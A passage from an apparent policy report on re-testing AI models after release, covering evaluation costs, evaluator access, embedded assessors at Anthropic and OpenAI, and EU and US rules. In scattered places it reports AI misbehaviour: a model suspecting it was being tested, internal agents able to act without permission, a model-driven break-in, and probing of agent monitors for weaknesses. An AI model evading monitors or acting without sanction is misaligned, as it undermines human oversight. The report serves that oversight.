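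Wallace and colleagues also looked at limiting the training data, a safeguard that an attacker cannot simply undo with further training. OpenAI had removed hazardous material from the model's training data and roughly halved several biology datasets. The model still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, which was trained without that halving.

The test is better evidence about fine-tuning than about future scaffolds. Many of the hacking attempts failed because the model managed its time badly, misused tools or gave up too soon, and a better scaffold might correct some of these mistakes. The researchers tried having the model propose several next steps and choose the best, among other methods. None of these additional methods raised scores by more than four percentage points, but the scaffolds were fairly simple. Re-testing gpt-oss with current tools would show how accurate the 2025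 estimate still is.

### What the outside reviewers could check

METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang reviewed OpenAI's method before the release and made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as highly urgent. OpenAI added training data on errors in laboratory procedures and created a new test from procedures not available online. It declined to run all its tests with a scaffold that chooses among several attempts, because it expected little further gain.

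METR (2025) made 17 of the recommendations and counted 8 as implemented, while OpenAI counted 9. OpenAI considered only recommendations it could carry out within 14 working days, and METR did not set out to assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and removed a reference to an unpublished draft at OpenAI's request.

More seriously, METR did not know what result would have counted as High. The earlier model o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, so the fourth, on errors in laboratory procedures, seemed especially important to the decision. OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds in advance, but did not reveal them or explain how it had chosen them. The reviewers could examine how hard OpenAI had tried to make the model dangerous, but they could not calculate how far the model remained below the High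 threshold.

The review also left out attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that extensively retrains the model for its own purposes and publishes the new weights. An attacker could then start from a more capable model without paying for the retraining.

### When a release gate is worth more than faster detection

A developer with limited staff may have to choose between improving its release test and finding problems sooner after release. A simple formula shows what the choice depends on. Let p be the probability that a released model has a dangerous flaw, h the harm it causes each month, d the number of months until someone finds and stops it, and K the harm that nobody can undo. The expected loss is

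p(hd + K).

A better release gate reduces p, while re-testing and live monitoring reduce d. Suppose p = 0.1, h = 10 and d = 12. The table compares a gate that halves p with faster detection that cuts d to 3. All numbers are invented, and the unit of harm is arbitrary.

| Harm that cannot be undone (K) | Neither | Better gate | Faster detection | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 6 | 3 | 1.5 |
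| 60 | 18 | 9 | 9 | 4.5 |
| 200 | 32 | 16 | 23 | 11.5 |

If all the harm stops when the company acts, faster detection is better, with a loss of 3 against 6. If K is 200, the gate is better, with a loss of 0.05 × (120 + 200) = 16 against 0.1 × (30 + 200) = 23. To find the break-even point, let d′ be the shorter detection time and set the two losses equal:

p(hd′ + K) = (p/2)(hd + K), so K = h(d − 2d′).

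Here that is 10 × (12 − 6) = 60. The probability p cancels out, so the developer can make this comparison without knowing how likely a flaw is. If faster detection cuts d by less than half, a gate that halves p is better even when K is zero.

K may be fairly small for a chatbot that has become too flattering, and a quick correction prevents most of the harm, but K could be enormous for a model that helps someone make a biological weapon. With an open-weight model, finding the flaw sooner does not stop it, so d stays the same and the formula shows no benefit from faster detection.

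The result also depends on when the irreversible harm happens. The formula assumes that all of K occurs however quickly the company responds, which is roughly true of a weapon design that leaks on the first day. But if the 200 units built up evenly over 12 months, stopping the model after 3 months would prevent 150 of them. Faster detection would then reduce the expected loss to 0.1 × (30 + 50) = 8, which is half the expected loss with the gate.

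The formula leaves out the cost of testing and the benefits people lose when a company delays a useful model. It treats monthly harm as constant, although harm may grow as more attackers learn about a flaw. It also assumes that the flaw exists at release, but a new scaffold can create a danger later.

### Releasing a model in stages

A developer can also give a model to a small group first and widen access as evidence accumulates. This limits the harm while the developer looks for flaws it missed. Harvey (2026) writes in *US Directive Forces Anthropic to Disable Fable 5 Worldwide* that Anthropic first gave Mythos only to selected partners because of its hacking skills. Fable 5 was the first model of that class open to ordinary Claude users.

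In the invented example with K = 0, suppose a three-month first stage reveals half the flaws and reaches so few people that monthly harm is only 1. If the developer fixes those flaws before the wider release, the expected loss is 0.1 × 3 + 0.05 × 120 = 6.3. That is almost as low as with the better gate, and the first users benefit from the model in the meantime.

But a small group of trusted partners is less likely to reveal misuse, because its members have little reason to attempt serious crimes. Wider access also brings in people who use the model in ways the partners never tried. The developer still needs expert attackers to test the safeguards at each stage, and must be willing to stop expanding access if the results are bad. If it sets the public launch date in advance, the first stage may serve mainly as a marketing preview.

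The developer of an open-weight model could first offer access through its own servers and publish the weights months later. In the meantime, it could re-test the model with new scaffolds and study real use while it could still withdraw the model. The developer would then have more evidence before publishing the weights, which cannot be undone, though unexpected problems could still emerge later.

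### Whether a promise to test later makes release too easy

Plans for later testing could make a company less careful before release. Under pressure to launch, it may play down a worrying result and promise to monitor the model closely. O'Brien and colleagues recognise the danger of relying too heavily on later corrections, but found that some companies had delayed models for safety tests while others had rushed products to market. They regard prevention before release as the best protection.

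When K = 200 in the formula, faster detection reduces the expected loss from 32 to 23. If the company then relaxes its release test and p rises from 0.1 to about 0.14, the loss returns to 32, which cancels the benefit. When K = 0, p would have to rise to 0.4 to cancel the benefit, so the objection is strongest for the dangers that are hardest to undo.

Companies that monitor their models after release sometimes hold one back. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that OpenAI decided in September not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar". The model was not yet on sale, so no customer's product stopped working. This single case does not show what OpenAI would have done if it had discovered the same problem six months after launch.

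A developer could make a promise of later testing more credible by publishing, before release, the date of the next test, the results that would lead to restrictions and the name of the body that decides. It could also make access to the model expire unless the test takes place on time. Customers would dislike the uncertainty, but a missed test would interrupt the company's sales instead of passing unnoticed.

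## Staff, money and access for repeated evaluation

A developer that promises to re-test a model on a set date needs staff and computing power. An outside evaluator also needs the developer's permission to use non-public versions of the model and non-public records. At least one evaluator has raised a lot of money recently, but developers still decide how much it may see.

### How the cost multiplies

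The computing cost of a test with AI agents is the product of six numbers:

models × versions × scaffolds × tasks × attempts × cost of one attempt.

Suppose an evaluator re-tests three models, each in its public version and in a version that almost never refuses. With two scaffolds, 200 tasks and six attempts at each task, that makes 3 × 2 × 2 × 200 × 6 = 14,400 attempts. The AI Security Institute paid about $10 for an average hacking attempt at its highest token budget, and at that price the re-test would cost $144,000. At $60 per attempt, roughly the price of the institute's most expensive ones, the re-test would cost $864,000.

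The evaluator can save money by making fewer attempts at each task, but the loss of precision depends on what it is measuring. On tasks like METR's, making one attempt at each task instead of six would cut the cost to $24,000 and increase the error in a model's overall score by only about 18%. When the evaluator compares results on the same tasks to find out whether a model has changed, the error could be about 2.4 times as large, because most of the uncertainty in that comparison comes from luck on individual attempts.

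Paying people to attempt the same tasks for comparison can cost more than the computing. In the earlier example, having three people attempt each of 200 eight-hour tasks cost $480,000. The tasks also have to get longer as models improve. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents can already complete some software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. If each task took a 40-hour week, the same comparison would cost $2.4 million. Most evaluators would have to use fewer tasks or guess how long people need, and accept a less precise result.

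Some test material is expensive to buy. Axios reported in July 2026 that the evaluation company EquiStamp had received a request for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, said that to do this responsibly he would have to buy information about such flaws, which can cost $50,000 to $100,000 per flaw. He would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. At those prices, twenty flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million, not counting the cost of running the models.

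An evaluator that buys a flaw must also decide whether to tell the software's maker. Keeping the flaw secret leaves everyone who uses the software exposed. If the evaluator discloses it, the maker can protect its users, but the flaw will probably become public and later models may learn about it in training.

Evaluators re-testing an older model can often avoid this expense by using flaws that researchers published after the model's training data ends. These flaws are a weaker test of whether the model can find flaws in well-defended software, but they show whether it can exploit a flaw it has not seen before.

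### What a second round costs

An evaluator that keeps its tasks and software can run the second round for much less than the first. The table shows which costs fall.

| Cost | In later rounds |
|---|---|
| Writing tasks and timing people on them | Falls sharply, except for tasks that have leaked or become too easy |
| Software for running the tests | Falls to the cost of maintenance |
| Contracts and security arrangements | Falls if the evaluator keeps its access |
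| Computing for each attempt | Recurs in full, though token prices may have dropped |
| Finding and adapting the best current scaffold | Recurs in full |
| Checking records for cheating and software faults | Recurs in full |

In the example above, the human comparison runs and computing cost $624,000 in the first round. If the evaluator has to replace a fifth of the tasks before the second round, it pays $96,000 for new human runs and $144,000 for computing. The total of $240,000 is about 38% of the original cost. Scaffold work adds to the cost of every round.

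Evaluators can also share some of the fixed costs. METR has released Hawk, its software for running very large numbers of tests, for use by others, including at least one government unit.

Staff time is harder to share. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes an assessment that took the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff eleven weeks, or 27.5 person-weeks. Doing the same at four companies twice a year would take 220 person-weeks a year, or about five full-time staff. That would cover only one question, how much AI speeds up the companies' research. Five questions of similar difficulty would require about 25 people.

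*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) puts METR's staff at about 35, and not all of them evaluate models. METR could probably hire more. In August 2026, it announced in its *Updates* that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, or about $2 million per employee. That money also has to fund research, and perhaps several years of work, but METR could still easily afford a $144,000 re-test.

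Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that expensive benchmarks, short testing windows and limited connections to the models all seem to result from companies taking part voluntarily. A company can ease several of these problems by giving an evaluator a faster connection, free computing and more time. If it refuses, the evaluator cannot fully make up for the lack of these things with money.

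Deeper access also creates a security risk, because an evaluator that holds a company's secrets is a target for attackers. METR had two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later systematically probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes they did not reach any sensitive information. An evaluator with standing access to unreleased models needs strong security even when it is not testing anything.

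### What each level of access can show

Evaluators need different access for different questions. The table runs roughly from the least access to the most.

| Access | What an evaluator can find out | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | What a customer can do with the model, its safeguards and the newest outside tools | Open to anyone until the company withdraws the model |
| Version without refusals or filters | What the model is capable of | Depends on the company |
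| Raw reasoning | Whether the model recognised a test or knew it was breaking a rule | Depends on the company |
| Weights | What a thief could achieve by fine-tuning, and some of what happens inside the model | Permanent for open-weight models, otherwise depends on the company |
| Internal documents and data | How staff use and monitor the model, and whether public reports match the company's own evidence | Depends on the company |
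| Desk inside the company | Which questions to ask, and whether staff agree with the official account | Depends on the company |

Evaluators can run many re-tests through the public interface. For example, to find out whether a new scaffold helps customers get past a model's safeguards, they should test the product that customers use. But tests of dangerous capabilities usually require a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests.

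Raw reasoning is most useful in tests of behaviour. For example, an evaluator who saw only Astra's actions in the AI Security Institute's hacking exercises could not have known that the model often suspected it was in a simulation.

Internal documents can reveal things that no test of a model would. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report. In the public version, Anthropic reported that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of 2. In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true overall figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. The public statement was defensible, but readers could easily have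 concluded that the company was much further from doubling its research speed than it believed.

Working inside the company helps evaluators learn what to ask for, because outsiders can request a document only if they know or guess that it exists. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, explained the value of talking to employees: "They help you find your blind spots."

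The outer levels are still necessary even with more access. Someone working in Anthropic's offices may know a great deal about its training data but nothing about a scaffold that a customer built last week.

### Access that ends at launch

Companies have often organised outside testing around launches. In survey answers published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said it gave outside assessors early checkpoints of its model o3 and the final launch candidates. OpenAI has supported independent tests of early checkpoints before deployment since GPT-4. This access suits a release test, but if it stops at launch, evaluators cannot properly repeat their work.

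Suppose an evaluator tests a version without refusals in June, and it solves 10% of a set of hacking tasks. In December the evaluator has only the public product, which solves 6%. The model may have refused some tasks, or a filter may have blocked them, so the evaluator can't tell whether the underlying ability has fallen, stayed the same or risen. Giving the public product a better scaffold doesn't solve this problem, because refusals may still hide part of the gain.

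The company could solve this by keeping the special version for as long as the model is on sale and opening it to the evaluator for a few weeks each year. It would have to store the version securely, since a model without refusals would be especially useful to a thief. It would also have to record the settings and keep the old software working. All this would cost little compared with training a model, but after launch a company has little reason to pay for it unless it has promised to.

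### METR's company-wide assessment

In early 2026, METR tried an assessment with no launch attached to it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and deals with the risks from AI agents that these companies use internally. It takes the company as its unit instead of a particular model. The work had four stages:

1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their raw reasoning. It also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast progress was.
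2. METR prepared a private report for each company.
3. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose.
4. METR wrote a public report on all four. It sent the companies a draft a week before the planned publication date, but they had no right to approve it.

METR combined its own tests with company information, system cards and other public sources. It concluded that the companies' internal agents could plausibly start a small operation without human knowledge or permission, but could not make it very hard for the companies to stop.

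This conclusion applied to the four weeks from 16 February to 16 March. METR published it on 19 May, about nine weeks after that period ended, and expected the risk to grow substantially in the coming months. A single assessment of this kind therefore goes out of date quickly, and METR tentatively planned another for late 2026.

METR considers periodic assessments of a company much more promising for risks from misalignment than assessments of one model at its launch. The periodic assessments include models that the company never intends to release, such as the one mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in, and a company can't avoid the assessments by delaying a launch. However, METR looked at each company's most capable internal models, which could miss a year-old public model with new tools, so someone still has to re-test older products.

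The companies had a good deal of control over the pilot. Each could leave without explanation until it approved the use of its non-public information. They could also redact or anonymize that information, and METR mentioned this only if it considered the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR acknowledges that some interesting supporting details were removed without notice to readers.

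The right to leave silently makes the result harder to interpret. A company that saw worrying findings in its private report could have withdrawn, so the companies that stayed may be the ones with less worrying findings. Readers can't tell whether another company began the process and left. METR could fix this by naming all participants at the start. Repeating the assessment would also help, because readers would notice if one of the four were missing from the next report.

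METR admits that its need for good relations with the companies affected its judgement. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It stands by its conclusions but says the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". METR probably could not have persuaded four competitors to take part on much stricter terms, and their participation gave the public information it would otherwise have lacked. This leniency would be harder to justify once the assessments became routine.

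### METR staff inside Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised continuing, employee-like access for embedded evaluators, who work inside a company while remaining employed by another organisation. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive this access. Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of the information would help malicious actors or competitors, so it would let evaluators see that information and publish their reasoning.

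METR's team at Anthropic has six members, who have company computers and a place to work. They can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026). Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026). But it can require them to remove certain sensitive information, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports.

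METR had already reviewed several of Anthropic's safety documents with less access. In an October 2025 review, METR (2025) checked a case that Anthropic had already made, using existing internal materials, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. Under the new arrangement, METR can look for evidence that Anthropic has not thought to include.

The first large result, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), appeared on 5 November. It examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews. According to a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the data they received included metrics from pre-training and reinforcement learning, the computing power used in each area, benchmark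 scores for internal models and forecasts for a future model.

METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, but was very unsure. The twofold estimate is based partly on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index, on which scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to Bot Mutiny, other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave results between 1.1 and 2.9.

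If the central estimate is right, AI now progresses as much in six months as it used to in a year. A company that tested often enough in 2025 may therefore need to test its newest models twice as often, which would double the recurring costs.

METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing but cannot check whether it supports METR's estimate.

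These redactions also make the assessment harder to repeat. If another organisation produces a different estimate in 2027, the public will not know whether Anthropic's progress has changed or the two teams interpreted the evidence differently. Anthropic could give each new team the full version of the previous report, so that at least the evaluators could compare the two estimates.

Anthropic also narrowed the work midway through by dropping a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. Bot Mutiny notes that METR had not yet reached any conclusion on this. METR could not insist on finishing the check, even though it had staff on site.

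Having access did not stop METR from disagreeing with Anthropic. On the same day, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but METR thought those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold already. Five days later, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold.

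### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised employee-like access in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has a narrower task than METR has at Anthropic.

Apollo Research has the largest of the teams whose size is public. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six people will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine training, evaluations and use by OpenAI's staff for attempts by models to undermine the methods people use to align and control them. They will also investigate whether monitors could detect such attempts from a model's reasoning.

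METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, looking for misaligned behaviour that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR can set its own priorities within the agreed limits. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Goodfire will study what happens inside OpenAI's models, and its main readers will be OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. It may still make the models safer, but it is less useful to outsiders who want to check the company's claims.

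Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has published unusually clear terms. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project, starting in early December, to review OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception:

- Its staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and read their raw reasoning.
- They can ask for more access, and OpenAI decides. Transluce will publish what it requested and whether OpenAI agreed.
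- OpenAI must approve each member of the team. It pays for the computing but does not pay Transluce or its staff.
- OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce may say publicly if these affected its conclusions.
- Transluce cannot publish results about models that remain internal. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings.
- Transluce can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and to the same committee.

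A board committee that reads the unredacted report is a useful safeguard because staff who request a redaction cannot hide the finding from everyone above them. But Transluce will tell the public nothing about the internal model, which may be the most capable one it sees. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

Critics have made the same complaint about the whole programme. Von Arx told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow, that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo Research's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which may discourage employees from raising embarrassing concerns.

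OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. They can also ask OpenAI to confirm in writing something they learned informally. Apollo Research can publish information from a conversation only if it has this confirmation or can establish the fact independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo Research can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

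Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but concludes that it falls short of Altman's promise. Both judgements seem right. OpenAI may well widen the scope it gives assessors after the pilots, and Transluce expects broader access in early 2027.

The bigger limitation for repeated testing is that these projects have end dates and focus on models during training and internal use. None of them commits OpenAI to letting an outsider re-test a public model a year later. Evaluators also need to return to check whether a company has fixed the problems they found. For example, METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. OpenAI says it has patched the weaknesses that affected the working system, but Bot Mutiny notes that METR has not verified this.

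### How independent the evaluators are

Gyges severely criticized the arrangement at Anthropic in September, a month before the company announced the team. Gyges argued that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few people and has only powers that Anthropic can take away.

METR has acknowledged some of the ties. Some of its staff have strong social connections to people at AI companies, and METR works in a shared research centre that also hosts some AI company staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to decline the audit. METR also has indirect financial links to Anthropic. It received $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Coefficient Giving, whose main funders have invested in Anthropic, paid for that programme. Gyges suspects the money was always meant for METR but admits being unable to prove it.

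METR's published criticisms of Anthropic are the best evidence that it is not merely trying to please its friends. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the automated research section of an earlier Anthropic Risk Report and wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." It objected that Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions. In November, it challenged Anthropic's position on the early-warning threshold.

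Social ties could still influence which questions evaluators ask and how hard they press for an answer, and readers would not see this in a published report. METR's admission that it left out some unflattering claims makes the concern more credible. People also move between evaluators and the companies. One member of METR's November team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. Such precautions help, but with only a few hundred experts in the field, it would be hard to find evaluators with no connections.

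Using several evaluators would reduce dependence on any one group. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early discussions with others, including Hugging Face. Staff at these organizations may know less about AI risk than METR's, but they are less likely to share the same friends, funders and assumptions.

METR takes no payment from Anthropic but accepts free tokens, which Gyges points out are worth money. It is reasonable for a developer to pay for testing its own product, but an evaluator may come to need the tokens so badly that it avoids offending the developer. METR can now pay for many ordinary tests itself, so the threat of losing access to unreleased models and internal data probably matters more.

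Gyges's point about staff is strongest if METR is supposed to oversee everything Anthropic does. Anthropic has thousands of employees, and six outsiders cannot follow all their work. They can investigate a few well-chosen questions, as the November assessment showed, though the plausible answers in that assessment still ranged from 1.3 to 3. A company that advertises its embedded evaluators should say which risks those evaluators have not had time to examine.

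The complaint about authority has no good answer. METR can publish a criticism, but it cannot compel Anthropic to hand over a document, postpone a launch or continue the arrangement. METR has acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access, which gives it a reason to hold back when the public most needs frank criticism.

Even an evaluator with complete access and no conflicts of interest can produce weak evidence. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to make outside evaluators' results useful now that companies have promised them access. Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at Hugging Face, also stresses expertise and repeatable tests alongside access in EconoTimes. For example, an evaluator who reads 50 internal documents and is reassured by them gives the public an informed opinion. If they also record what they asked for, what they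 tested and which results would have changed their mind, another team can repeat the work and see whether the answer has changed.

### The comparison with bank examiners

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. Both spend long enough inside an organisation to learn how it works, so they can notice changes that a visitor would miss, but they can also come to sympathise with the people they see every day.

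Bank examiners have much more power than evaluators of AI companies. In the United States, the law entitles examiners to see a bank's records, and the bank cannot end the examination because it dislikes the findings. Their agency can order the bank to change its practices. The agency that supervises national banks also covers most of its costs with fees that those banks must pay, so no bank can punish an examiner by withholding money. Evaluators of AI companies could have a similar source of income if all frontier developers paid into a common fund and an independent body chose who tested whom.

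METR can tell the public what it concluded and whether the company withheld evidence, which is an advantage over bank examiners, who keep most of their findings confidential. Publicity gives METR some influence, particularly over a company that wants a reputation for safety, but less over one that doesn't mind criticism.

Legal authority would not be enough either. Examiners found weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank before it collapsed in 2023, but the Federal Reserve concluded in its own review that they had not made the bank fix them quickly enough. An AI evaluator with the right to enter a company would have the same problem unless someone had a duty to act on bad results.

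## Laws and pledges that reach past release

An outside evaluator can criticise an AI company, but only a public authority can make it act. How far a rule reaches past release depends on what triggers a new evaluation, who may demand evidence, how soon the company must report an incident, and what an authority may order. The table compares the main European and American rules on these points as of December 2026.

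| Rule | What starts a new evaluation | Who may demand evidence | Deadline for reporting incidents | What an authority may order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice (in force) | A material change in the model, its tools or its use | The European Commission, which can also test the model | 2 to 15 days | New safeguards, restriction, withdrawal or recall |
| California's SB 53 (in force) | A new or substantially modified model | Nobody can demand access to a model, but large companies send the state summaries | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Nothing directly, though the state can seek fines in court |
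| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | A new or substantially modified model | A new state office oversees companies' disclosures | 72 hours | Nothing directly, though the state can seek fines in court |
| Executive Order 14409 (in force) | A company volunteers an unreleased model | Nobody | None | Nothing |
| White House accord (voluntary) | Nothing specific | An auditor the company hires | None | Nothing |

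### The EU's duties for the most capable models

The EU AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", meaning those that could cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of these models must test them, reduce their systemic risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents.

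These duties began in August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market by then. The Commission gained the power to enforce the duties on 2 August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Act does not set a testing schedule. Most of the detail is in the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues. Signing the Code is voluntary, and companies that sign can use it to show that they comply with the Act. A company that refuses, as Meta did in July 2025, has the same legal duties and must show the Commission in some other way that it meets them.

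A company that signs must carry out a full risk assessment before release. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the company must also do so before a significant update. Between full assessments, the company runs lighter tests at trigger points it chooses, such as a date, a new tool or an increase in the computing power available for each answer. If these tests, live monitoring or an incident reveal a problem, the company must look more closely.

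The company explains to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, why it considers a model's risks acceptable. This document is called a Model Report. The company must update it when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the explanation. The Code's examples include:

- further training, additional tools or more computing power for each answer;
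- a material change in how people use the model or build it into other systems;
- serious incidents or near misses, including those involving similar models;
- better evaluation methods, or developments that make the earlier tests less valid.

This covers nearly every way in which a released model can become more dangerous, including a better scaffold built by an outside company. If the developer makes the change itself, it must finish the new assessment and the updated report before offering the change to customers. If the change is outside its control, it must do so within "a reasonable amount of time". In both cases, the developer is the first to judge whether the change is material.

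The Code also requires companies to report at least every six months on their most capable models, with the three exceptions that OpenAI copied into its own policy. A developer can therefore stop reporting every six months on an older model once it sells a more capable one, but it must still respond to a material change.

Samwald and colleagues suggest that companies monitor live models by following user complaints, bug bounties, public leaderboards, software repositories and forums where people discuss misuse. The rules on live monitoring also require companies to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable public version of a model, to its reasoning, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. The rules make an exception for models that are similarly safe to one already assessed.

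This could let evaluators keep using the special versions that they often lose at launch. But the Code does not define an adequate number of evaluators, and each company writes its own criteria for choosing them, so a company could admit two friendly organisations and argue that it had complied.

### Reporting deadlines in the EU

The Act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Code turns this into deadlines for a first report, which depend on the harm.

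| Harm | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The company then sends an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The law firm act legal writes in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* that companies must track and document incidents throughout a model's life, so they need a working system for this before an incident happens.

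The reporting period starts when the company learns its model was involved, which can be well after the harm. OpenAI took nine days to link the Hugging Face break-in to its models, so under the five-day deadline its first report would have been due two weeks after the break-in. It is also unclear whether the Code covers a research model that its developer never intends to sell.

### What the AI Office can demand and order

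The European Commission can ask a developer for documents and information. If these are not enough to judge whether the developer is complying, the AI Office may test the model under Article 92 of the EU AI Act. It may also test a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. Neither power is tied to a model's release date, so the office could test a model that had been on sale for two years.

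The European Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, sets out what access the office can require. This can include the weights, the source code, the servers that run the model and everything the developer's own employees can use. The Commission can also set minimum connection speeds and make the developer switch off logs that would show what the evaluators were doing. Evaluators working under voluntary agreements have had to negotiate for much less access.

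The Commission can hire independent experts to do the testing. When judging their independence, it must consider any contracts they have had with AI developers in at least the previous 12 months. This precaution is sensible, but many of the most experienced evaluators have such contracts. If the Commission applies the rule strictly, it may have to train new people or rely on less experienced ones.

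Article 93 lets the Commission request safeguards when an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk. Where necessary and appropriate, the Commission may also request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a developer that does not comply with these requests.

In an emergency, the Commission can act before it opens formal proceedings, for instance by keeping a model off the market. It needs initial evidence that the developer has broken the Act and that there is an urgent risk of serious damage. A breach could be hard to show if the developer complied with the Act and an outsider's new scaffold created the danger. The Commission would then have to use the slower route under Article 93.

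The July regulation also lets the Commission reopen a closed case if a model's systemic risks change significantly. The AI Office has the power to test released models but no duty to re-test them on a fixed date. How often it tests them will depend on its staff and its willingness to confront large companies.

### An example: a released model gets a new tool

Suppose a company that has signed the Code releases a model in June. In its Model Report, the company concludes that the risk of cyberattacks is acceptable because the model cannot keep a long attack going without human help. In November, the company wants to give customers a remote computer where the model can run programs for days at a time.

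The new tool affects the company's stated reason for considering the model safe, so the company has to reassess the risk and update the Model Report before it switches the tool on. It must send the update to the AI Office within five business days. The office does not have to approve the tool first, so the company could launch it on Monday and send the updated report on Friday.

If the company decides that the tool makes no material difference, it can launch without updating the report. The AI Office might hear about the tool only from the next six-monthly report, a news story or an incident. The office could then demand the records behind the decision and test the model with the tool attached.

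In December, a customer uses the tool to attack a power company and causes serious, irreversible disruption. The developer must report this within two days of learning that its model was involved. The Commission could ask the developer to remove the tool, and could seek a recall if that did not make the model safe enough.

California's law would require less. The developer would have to publish a new transparency report if the tool made the model a "substantially modified version", but each large developer's own policy sets out how it decides this. The attack also might not count as a reportable incident. If it injured nobody and caused $200 million in damage, it would fall below the threshold for a catastrophe, which is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage.

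Federal rules would require nothing in November or December, because the main federal testing scheme deals with models before release.

### Executive Order 14409

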